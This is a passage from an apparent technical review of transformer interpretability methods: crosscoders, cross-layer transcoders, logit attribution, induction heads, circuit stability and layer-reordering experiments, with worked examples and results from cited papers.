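Another approach keeps a separate SAE for each layer and matches their entries afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs the entries of two SAEs one to one so that their encoder and decoder weights are as similar as possible. Pairings can be chained, so a match from layer 10 to 11 and another from 11 to 12 give a match from 10 to 12. The hypothesis is that chained matches become less accurate with distance. A language model evaluated them by comparing the descriptions of matched features along 100 paths of 16 layers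 and judging whether their meanings were the same.

If each match along such a path were correct 95% of the time and errors were independent, only about 46% of paths would contain no errors after 15 steps. One-to-one pairing also matches every entry to another, even if the next layer has erased its feature. Because the method compares weights, it works best when features keep their directions, which is the assumption being tested.

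*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares features as distributions instead. It matches them using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It then merges related features from several layers into one "supernode". This makes diagrams of a computation smaller, but a supernode can hide differences between the features it combines.

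Matching features across layers could be easier if the dictionaries were linked during training. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains them in order from the last layer to the first. The last dictionary is trained to preserve the model's output distribution, and each earlier one is trained to predict the active features of the next. Including a feature that persists but doesn't affect the output would do little to meet these objectives, whereas an ordinary SAE would need it to reconstruct the state.

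### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give two reasons for not using one layer as the unit of analysis. First, separate SAEs for each layer list the same feature repeatedly. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three of them. The SAEs would list 13 features (5 + 5 + 3) where a researcher needs only three. Second, neighbouring layers may build a feature jointly, each adding part of it, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE for one layer could then find only an incomplete version of the feature.

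Their solution, a *crosscoder*, gives each feature one activity level and a separate direction at every layer. If aˡ is the state after layer l, the crosscoder computes:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ aˡ + b)

âˡ = W_decˡ f + bˡ

It reads all layers together to get one list f of active features, then uses that list to rebuild the state at each layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activity by the summed lengths of its directions:

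Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖

A multi-layer SAE matches features across layers by their direction, while a crosscoder matches them by the inputs on which they are active. A crosscoder can therefore follow a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. The crosscoder also described the whole model with far fewer active features. But at large training budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

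Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still changed substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. In a crosscoder trained on the input and output of a single MLP, many features appeared on both sides, but the correlation between each feature's two directions was low. The MLP seems to pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction, which may be one cause of the changes across layers. These results are preliminary but are more direct evidence of drift than features switching off in multi-layer SAEs.

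A crosscoder can also exaggerate drift by combining different features into one entry. For example, "this token is Barack" and "say Obama next" are different features, but they nearly always occur together, so a crosscoder could merge them into an entry that points along the first feature's direction in early layers and the second's in later ones. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) note in *fmxcoders* that nothing in the training objective prevents this, because the objective measures each layer's reconstruction separately.

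They also question whether crosscoder features really draw on many layers. Researchers had judged this from the lengths of a feature's directions, which are similar across layers. Demou and colleagues instead set the input from one layer to zero and measured the relative change in the feature's activity, Sₗ. They define a feature's functional coherence as:

Σₗ Sₗ / maxₗ Sₗ

This formula gives 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if eight layers matter equally. For a crosscoder trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, the average was about 2, but applying the formula to the lengths of the directions gave more than 7.

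The model's own features may still last for more than two layers. If a feature stays in the residual stream, a crosscoder can read its strength from any layer where it is present, so it doesn't need to use them all. To get the crosscoder to use all the layers, Demou and colleagues hid each layer at random 5% of the time and made the layers share parameters. Average coherence roughly doubled. In Gemma 2 2B, an entry that detects US states and cities used nearly all the layers, while an entry that detects digits used only one.

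Using other layers more did not improve the dictionary on every test. On six text-classification tasks with Pythia-410M, features from the standard crosscoder scored an average of 47 out of 100, compared with 65 for single-layer SAEs. Sharing parameters without hiding layers raised the score to 74 but left coherence at about 2. Hiding layers as well doubled coherence, but the score fell to 68. Most of the improvement in classification therefore came from something other than wider use of layers.

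### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary crosscoder needs the states from every layer before it can say which features are active, so it can't show the order in which the model computes them. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) restores the order. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP there and in all later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as:

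aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the state that layer l's features read, aˡ is their activity and ŷˡ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets activity below a learned threshold to zero. The sum includes features from layer l and all earlier layers, and each layer's features have their own directions for writing to layer l.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with a CLT while keeping its attention heads. For an 18-layer model, the version with the largest CLT (10 million features) predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases.

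They then drew graphs of how features influenced each other on a prompt. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In the CLT graphs, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, compared with 37% in the per-layer graphs. A more lenient measure, which also counts partial explanations, was similar for both (0.80 and 0.78). Like the path expansion for attention-only models, the graphs take the attention patterns as given.

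The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows where the shorter paths come from. With separate transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced the chain with features in layer 1. This is helpful if later layers merely strengthen the same feature. But the graph from the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph did not. If the original model contains that interaction, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

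### Correct outputs from the wrong mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues call an explanation mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps the original model uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a transcoder for a single layer to show that an accurate reconstruction can still be unfaithful.

The layer to be explained takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

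yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p. The original layer has no such feature, but adding it lowers the sparsity penalty because p then activates one feature instead of three.

The error shows up when the input changes. Suppose the extra feature writes p · ReLU(p·x − 2). For x = p, the dot product is 3 and the output is correct. If the first number in x falls to 0.9, the output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), while the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). Olah largely removed the problem by also training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives, which describe how each output responds to each input. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition adds small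 derivatives unrelated to the main mechanism.

A CLT can make such errors in more ways because its features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of Boolean logic, CLTs can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produce the same results. Suppose one MLP derives "Texas" from "Dallas" and a later MLP derives "Austin" from "Texas". A CLT feature that detects "Dallas" could write "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the second, and both predictions would be right. But if a researcher changed "Texas" to "California" between the two layers, the real model would move towards "Sacramento", while the CLT feature would still write "Austin".

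The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use only weakly discourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. Four directions of length 1 form a vector of length 2 (the square root of 4), whereas four separate features with one such direction each would have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features. A crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths at each layer, so writing to four layers is penalized four times as much as writing to one.

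Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same changes to the original model and to a CLT model adjusted to match the original exactly on one prompt. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. They recommend using the graphs to form hypotheses and testing them on the original model.

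### Beliefs spread over several layers

Dictionaries that cover several layers are built on the assumption that a feature may be incomplete at any single layer. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows the full list of features it should have. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided the problem by training small transformers on sequences from sources they had designed.

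Each source was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is. If η is the observer's current belief, written as a list of probabilities, then after token x the new belief is:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from any hidden state to any other while emitting x. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to one. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for these beliefs in the transformer's residual stream.

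In one process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from single layers, including the last. The other process emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and then repeats. No single layer was enough to recover the beliefs for this process, but when Shai and colleagues joined the states from all layers into one long vector, the regression recovered the 36 possible beliefs well. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and were much less related to differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

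Their theory explains why the last layer can lose this information. An observer who expects the first bit of a new triple and one who expects the second both give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but they make different predictions about later bits. The last layer only has to produce next-token probabilities, so it can drop this distinction. Later token positions still need the distinction, but they can get it from earlier layers through attention.

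This is the clearest example of information that a linear method can't find in any one layer. Suppose a number s can be −1, 0 or 1, and one layer stores s while the next stores |s|. Then (s + |s|)/2 is 1 when s equals 1 and 0 otherwise. It is a linear function of the two stored values together, but not of either one alone. The first layer still has enough information to determine whether s equals 1, because it stores s. Shai and colleagues did not test whether a nonlinear probe could recover the beliefs from one layer. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

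Their processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and beliefs about natural language would be too complex to fit in a residual stream without compression. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the theory to predict intermediate states, treating attention as the step that moves information to build up the belief. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests a more realistic case, a model trained on text that another model wrote while researchers steered it through eight hidden states. A linear regression on the residual stream at a single layer recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs, so a belief can be readable without combining layers even in natural-looking text.

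## Explaining what a single layer writes

Decoding a state shows what the residual stream contains after a layer, but not how the layer changed it. Every MLP neuron and attention head reads from the stream and writes to it through fixed weights, so researchers can study these weights to try to work out what activates each neuron or head and what it then adds.

### What an MLP neuron reads and writes

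Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ holds its output weights, and f is the nonlinear function. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, because the MLP works like a memory that returns a stored value when the input matches its key.

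They tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in later layers had more to do with meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

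However, the passages that activate a neuron most strongly may not be typical of the text it responds to. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on an ordinary passage, so an average neuron must be active on a large share of all text. Its top 25 passages, from a corpus of over 100 million tokens, show only its strongest activations.

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied them by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with a whole state. They then compared each neuron's top token with the word that followed its strongest training passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but they matched up to 3.5% of the time in later layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons did far better, such as one in layer 15 whose top token was "part". That word came next in 92% of the neuron's 50 strongest passages, as in "owing in large part". The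 early layers may have done poorly because they use different coordinates.

Checking only the top token is a strict test, so *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) looked at the top 30. In GPT-2, annotators could link 37% of these tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The readings were also useful for changing the model's behaviour. Increasing the weight of just 10 values made GPT-2's output almost 50% less toxic.

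A neuron's immediate effect on a token's logit is the product of two numbers. The first is the dot product of the neuron's value vector with the token's unembedding vector, which is the same for every input. The second is the neuron's activity, which depends on the input. Suppose the dot product is 2 for "coffee" and −1 for "chair". At an activity of 0.5, the neuron adds 1 to the logit for "coffee" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit for "chair". This multiplies the two tokens' probabilities by about 2.7 and 0.6, before the softmax normalizes them.

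Whole updates were much harder to interpret than single values. When Geva and colleagues projected complete MLP outputs onto the vocabulary and ignored punctuation and very common words, annotators could link only 12% of GPT-2's top tokens to a concept, no better than for random vectors. The earlier study had similarly found that, in at least 68% of cases, an MLP's top token differed from the top token of each of its neurons. An update combines hundreds of values, so even with a good description of each neuron, we may not be able to tell what the whole layer promotes.

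Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. The neuron's activity is the product of the two results and can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) therefore describes positive and negative activity separately. Individual neurons may still be a reasonable unit of analysis, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found them only slightly harder to interpret than SAE features.

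A key can also depend on what another layer wrote. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the state combines "the current token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael", which an attention head must already have copied to that position. MLPs use this combination as a key to look up facts about the player.

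### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues call the part of an attention head that determines where it looks its query-key (QK) circuit, and the part that determines what it copies its output-value (OV) circuit. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, a head reads the token embeddings directly, so each circuit can be written as a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token:

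QK table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's query, key, value and output matrices. The QK table gives the attention score between any two tokens, ignoring position. The OV table gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

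The tables can explain strange mistakes. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From either "in" or "at", the head attends to "keep", and its OV table links "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". But the OV table doesn't depend on the attending word, so the same head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

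Ten of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token tended to make that token more likely to come next. The tables are incomplete for later layers of a deeper model, because heads there read a state that earlier layers have already changed.

### Scoring an update by its direct effect

*Direct logit attribution* gives every update a score for a particular output token. Since the final state is a sum, a token's logit is one too. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write it as:

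logit(w) = x₀ · u_w + Σₗ Attnₗ · u_w + Σₗ MLPₗ · u_w

Here u_w is the unembedding vector for token w, x₀ is the embedding, and Attnₗ and MLPₗ are the outputs of the sublayers in layer l. Researchers often compare two tokens by subtracting one token's logit from the other's.

Suppose a one-layer model has to choose between "has" and "have", with unembedding vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). The scores might be as follows, ignoring normalisation, which would not change their relative sizes:

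| Source | Vector | "has" | "have" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Attention | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| MLP | (3, −1) | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Final state | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 | +3 |

A lead of 3 logits makes "has" about 20 times as likely as "have". The MLP seems to produce this lead, while attention seems to favour "have".

Ferrando and colleagues found that "has" led by 3.1 logits when GPT-2 Small continued "A report about the Impressionists". By the middle layers, the state at each position mixes information from several tokens, so they estimated each token's share of it to find which words in the prompt were responsible. For example, if the states at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, then "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits. For the prompt about the report, this method correctly identified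 "report", the singular noun that determines the verb. On a range of grammatical tests, their methods matched the relevant words better than standard alternatives did.

### Effects that pass through later layers

A direct score leaves out everything later layers do with an update. Suppose the attention sublayer in the example also writes along a third direction, orthogonal to both words' unembedding vectors. Its direct score is still −2. But if the MLP is active only when its input has a component along that direction, removing the attention output also removes the MLP's +4. The lead of "has" then falls from 3 logits to 1, so the attention sublayer was helping "has" even though its direct score favoured "have".

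Some models rely heavily on such indirect effects. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) reports that in CLIP, which matches images with text, the direct effects of MLPs are nearly the same for every image, so it explains what the neurons do by following their outputs through later attention layers.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add indirect effects to the interpretation of SAE features. Each feature has a reading direction k in the SAE's encoder and a writing direction v in its decoder. The logit lens would score the tokens a feature promotes by applying the unembedding directly to v. Query Lens first multiplies v by the Jacobians of all later sublayers:

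scores = W_U [Π (I + J)] v

As with the Jacobian lens, I represents the skip path, and J represents how a later sublayer responds to a small change. A second version works backwards from k to the embeddings to estimate which input tokens activate the feature.

Lee and colleagues listed the top 25 tokens from each version and tested each list in two ways. For the input score, they took the token that activated the feature most strongly in each of at least 20 sentences and calculated the percentage of these tokens that appeared in the list. For the output score, they increased the feature's activity after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and counted how many of the 25 most promoted tokens appeared in the list.

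| Model | Input: logit lens | Input: Query Lens | Output: logit lens | Output: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens was much better at identifying what activates a feature, but only slightly better at predicting what the feature promotes. For the two largest models, the confidence intervals of the output scores overlap. A simpler method sets the feature to a fixed value and records how the logits change. It came within two percentage points of Query Lens on outputs when the researchers chose the best value for each model.

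Query Lens made the lists easier to interpret. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer, the logit lens gave fragments such as "resil" and "stru", whereas Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". Both methods did worse on features far from the embeddings when reading inputs, and far from the unembedding when reading outputs, but Query Lens had its greatest advantage over the logit lens on those features.

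Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace, which they call a channel. In GPT-2 Small, they trained compact linear maps to predict how each later layer responds to features written earlier. Maps for the same receiving layer overlapped much more than maps for different ones, and the overlap fell as the receiving layers got further apart. But as the paper defines it, overlap compares the directions in which layers respond, not the directions they read, so this result supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

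Even a good list of tokens may miss how a feature's effects change with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested whether 10,632 features related to cities and countries, taken from three types of SAE, had consistent effects on later computation. Only 25 had effects that followed a single direction across contexts. Some of the others had effects confined to a few dimensions, but the method found no defined pattern for more than half.

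### Writes that later layers delete

Direct scores can also mislead when a later layer removes what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with states of 512 numbers. They measured how much of an earlier write b was still present in a state a:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

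A ratio of 1 means the write is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the original write.

To check that these heads were responding to the write, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the write from the input that determines what the heads copy. The deletion mostly stopped, and the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12.

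Direct logit attribution therefore credits the first-layer head with a write that hardly reaches the output. For example, given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top", and the head appears to contribute to this preference. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, because its output tends to point towards "bottom" whatever the prompt. The same happened with three other prompts designed to exploit this tendency. The scores of other high-scoring heads changed sharply, as they should if those heads were using the prompt.

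The scores still add up to the correct logit, because the deleting heads get negative scores that offset most of the first head's contribution. The mistake is to interpret the first head's score alone. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers and using patching to measure indirect effects. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common such deletion is. Interventions can also be hard to interpret, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, which is known as self-repair.

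### A two-layer induction head

Induction heads continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again, an induction head makes "urs" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found that this takes two heads in different layers. The first head attends to the previous token and copies it to the current position. The second attends to a position whose previous token matches the current token, then copies the token there.

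Suppose the vocabulary contains only these three tokens, and each state has six coordinates. The first three show the current token, and the last three start at zero. The first head copies the previous token into them. The second head compares the current-token coordinates of the position it is working on with the previous-token coordinates of every position, and multiplies the result by 10. For the text "D urs ley D", the scores from the last position are:

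| Position | Token | Current token | Previous token | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | urs | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 10 |
| 3 | ley | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | D | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The softmax turns these scores into an attention weight of more than 99.9% on position 2. The head copies the current token from that position, and the model predicts "urs".

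Suppose a researcher studies the second head alone, computing its QK table from the embeddings as in a one-layer model. The embeddings have zeros in the last three coordinates, so every entry in the table is zero. The head therefore appears to attend to all tokens equally.

The algebra shows what is missing. Let W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K for the second head, let W_OV = W_O W_V for the first, and let e(t) be the embedding of token t. After the first layer, the state at position 2 is e(urs) + W_OV e(D). The part of the attention score that comes from the final "D" is:

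e(D)ᵀ W_QK e(urs) + e(D)ᵀ W_QK W_OV e(D)

The first term is an entry in the apparently meaningless table. The second uses the product W_QK W_OV, an example of virtual weights between the two heads. A table computed from this product has 10 where the two tokens match and 0 elsewhere, so it implements the rule "find a position preceded by the current token". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the second head's keys depend on the first head's output. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalent links through queries and values.

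A trained model mixes these coordinates, so the pattern isn't visible in individual weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the combined table. Positive eigenvalues indicate that groups of tokens tend to match themselves, and those of induction heads were overwhelmingly positive. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language could not help.

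Reading each head alone is still partly informative. A researcher who watches the second head on real text can see that it attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, but not how it finds that position. Describing the first head as copying the previous token is accurate but doesn't explain why the copy is useful.

The same behaviour can also have more than one mechanism. A first-layer head could in principle find the earlier "D" and copy its position, so that the second head could attend to the next position. According to *Induction heads—illustrated*, this mechanism is unavailable when a model uses position only to calculate attention, because heads then have no positional information to copy unless the model recomputes it.

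Induction heads also matter in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models learned patterns in artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues more broadly that induction heads play a major role whenever large models learn from their prompts.

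### Do explained parts explain the whole?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that interpretable parts don't necessarily make an interpretable system. He knows how a transistor works, how to build a processor from transistors, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, but he doesn't understand what the trained network is doing. He is arguing against the idea that thousands of researchers could explain a whole model by each explaining one small circuit.

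Some readers replied that composition can destroy interpretability but doesn't have to. Engineers build complicated systems that people can still understand, partly by limiting how the components interact. Others doubted that anyone understands such systems well enough to guarantee their behaviour. One defender of the approach conceded that equally powerful systems might be much easier to build if they did not need to be interpretable.

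The reply works best for systems that people design, such as the hand-written transformers in *The Transformer Cookbook*. Nobody chose the connections in a trained language model, so researchers have to check case by case whether they are understandable. The induction head is encouraging because two simple descriptions and the link between them explain the behaviour. *Circuit mechanism for compositional induction in transformer* reports a similar success in a small model, where researchers described a circuit as a program and used that description to make precise edits.

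But the number of possible links grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can be linked through queries, keys or values. Links are also easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model depended on only one earlier head. After fixing a bug in their code, they found that two of the induction heads also used another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

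Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits, the sets of components responsible for particular behaviours, give stable descriptions of tasks in larger models. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used an automated method to estimate the importance of every component and kept the top 10%. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

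A circuit is *consistent* if the same components recur across examples of a task. Li and Subramani built a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the examples, then measured how much of each example's circuit it covered. A circuit is *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. They measured this as the difference between the two drops in accuracy, in percentage points. The table shows results for their two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP:

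| Circuit made of | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were stable but nearly interchangeable between tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but changed from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

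The size of the units probably explains part of this contrast. Removing a whole MLP removes thousands of neurons, including many that other tasks need, so low specificity doesn't mean that the MLP writes the same thing for every task. Two science questions may need different facts, so their circuits can share few neurons and both be correct. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six task circuits were MLPs, and Li and Subramani suggest that these MLPs do general-purpose work.

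The disagreement between methods is harder to dismiss. For the same task, circuits of heads and MLPs found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Explaining every component in a circuit could therefore give different accounts of the same task, depending on which method found the circuit.

Given these results, a single fixed circuit per task seems a poor way to combine explanations of separate components. Li and Subramani suggest that circuits may need to vary with the input. *Query Circuits* takes this approach by tracing how information flows through the model for one prompt, so it explains a single answer rather than the task in general.

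## Experiments that skip, swap and reorder layers

Researchers can test whether layers share coordinates, without a lens or a dictionary, by running a trained model's layers in the wrong order or leaving some out and measuring how much worse the model gets. Layer 20, for example, normally receives only the state that layer 19 produced. If it still does useful work on the state from layer 12 or layer 25, those states must be at least partly in a format that layer 20 can use. Veit and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on image networks in 2016, and similar experiments on language models followed.

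### What a change of order tests

Leaving out one layer is a fairly weak test. Without layer 5, layer 6 receives its usual input minus layer 5's update. If this update is a tenth as long as the state and at right angles to it, the new input has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the usual one. Layer 6 might still work after such a small change, however the layers encode information.

Swapping two neighbours is also ambiguous. Let F and G be the updates that two layers compute:

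normal order: x + F(x) + G(x + F(x))

swapped: x + G(x) + F(x + G(x))

In either order, both layers add an update to the residual stream. Swapping them doesn't change the result if neither layer's update depends on what the other wrote, for instance because one deals with punctuation and the other with people's names. This is true even if the two layers have no directions in common. Neighbouring layers may also share a format that distant layers do not.

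Moving a layer a long way is a more demanding test, especially if the researchers also compare the result with removing the layer. If the layer turned unfamiliar states into nonsense, the model would perform better without it. So if the model performs better with the layer in the wrong place than without it, the layer must be able to use something in those states.

### Rearranging Llama 2 and BERT

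In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, who each add a few strokes to a canvas or pass it on. The researchers rearranged the layers of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, and the 24-layer version of BERT. They did not retrain Llama 2, but BERT's standard tests include some fine-tuning, so it had a chance to adapt.

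When they skipped single layers of Llama 2 or swapped neighbours, the first and last few layers were sensitive, and skipping an early layer ruined the model's word predictions. The layers in between tolerated both changes fairly well. Sun and colleagues then altered a whole block in the middle of the network, which ranged from a single layer to nearly all of them. The table shows the changes for an imaginary six-layer model in which layers 2 to 5 form the block, from the least to the most damaging in Llama 2:

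| Change to the middle block | Layers the model runs |
|---|---|
| Parallel, repeated three times | 1, then the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 three times over, then 6 |
| Random order | for example 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 |
| Reverse order | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 6 |
| Parallel | 1, then the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 6 |
| Skip | 1, 6 |
| Copies of the centre layer | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 |

Reversing the block did less damage than skipping it, so the reversed layers evidently still contributed something useful. This is good evidence for a shared format, because most of those layers received states from a very different depth than usual. But performance fell steadily as the block grew, so the usual order matters too.

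The result for parallel layers has a partly arithmetical explanation. If M layers all read the same state x and the model averages their outputs, the new state is:

x + (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_M(x)) / M

With ten layers in the block, each update is added at a tenth of its normal strength. Repeating the block lets more of each update through, and the best number of repetitions did grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that repetition may also help because some layers contribute only after others have made changes they depend on.

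Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most damage, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing. The middle layers must therefore do different jobs in a common format, since the copies would have changed nothing if they all did the same job. When Sun and colleagues looked into why copying is worse than skipping, they found that the repeated layer pushed the state further and further from its normal values, whereas skipping left the similarities between layers much as they were.

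Nearly all these changes lowered scores most on mathematical word problems and science questions, and less on tests of common sense. With a few layers run in parallel, Llama 2 set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50, and gave a total of 192.50 instead of 243. This error fits the idea that some calculations within a single pass have to happen in sequence, though one example can't establish that arithmetic is the weak point.

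When Sun and colleagues skipped the same percentage of layers in each Llama 2 model, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions lost performance at about the same rate as the small one. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, particularly to having its layers reordered, so models of similar size and general design can differ in how interchangeable their layers are.

### Four proposed stages

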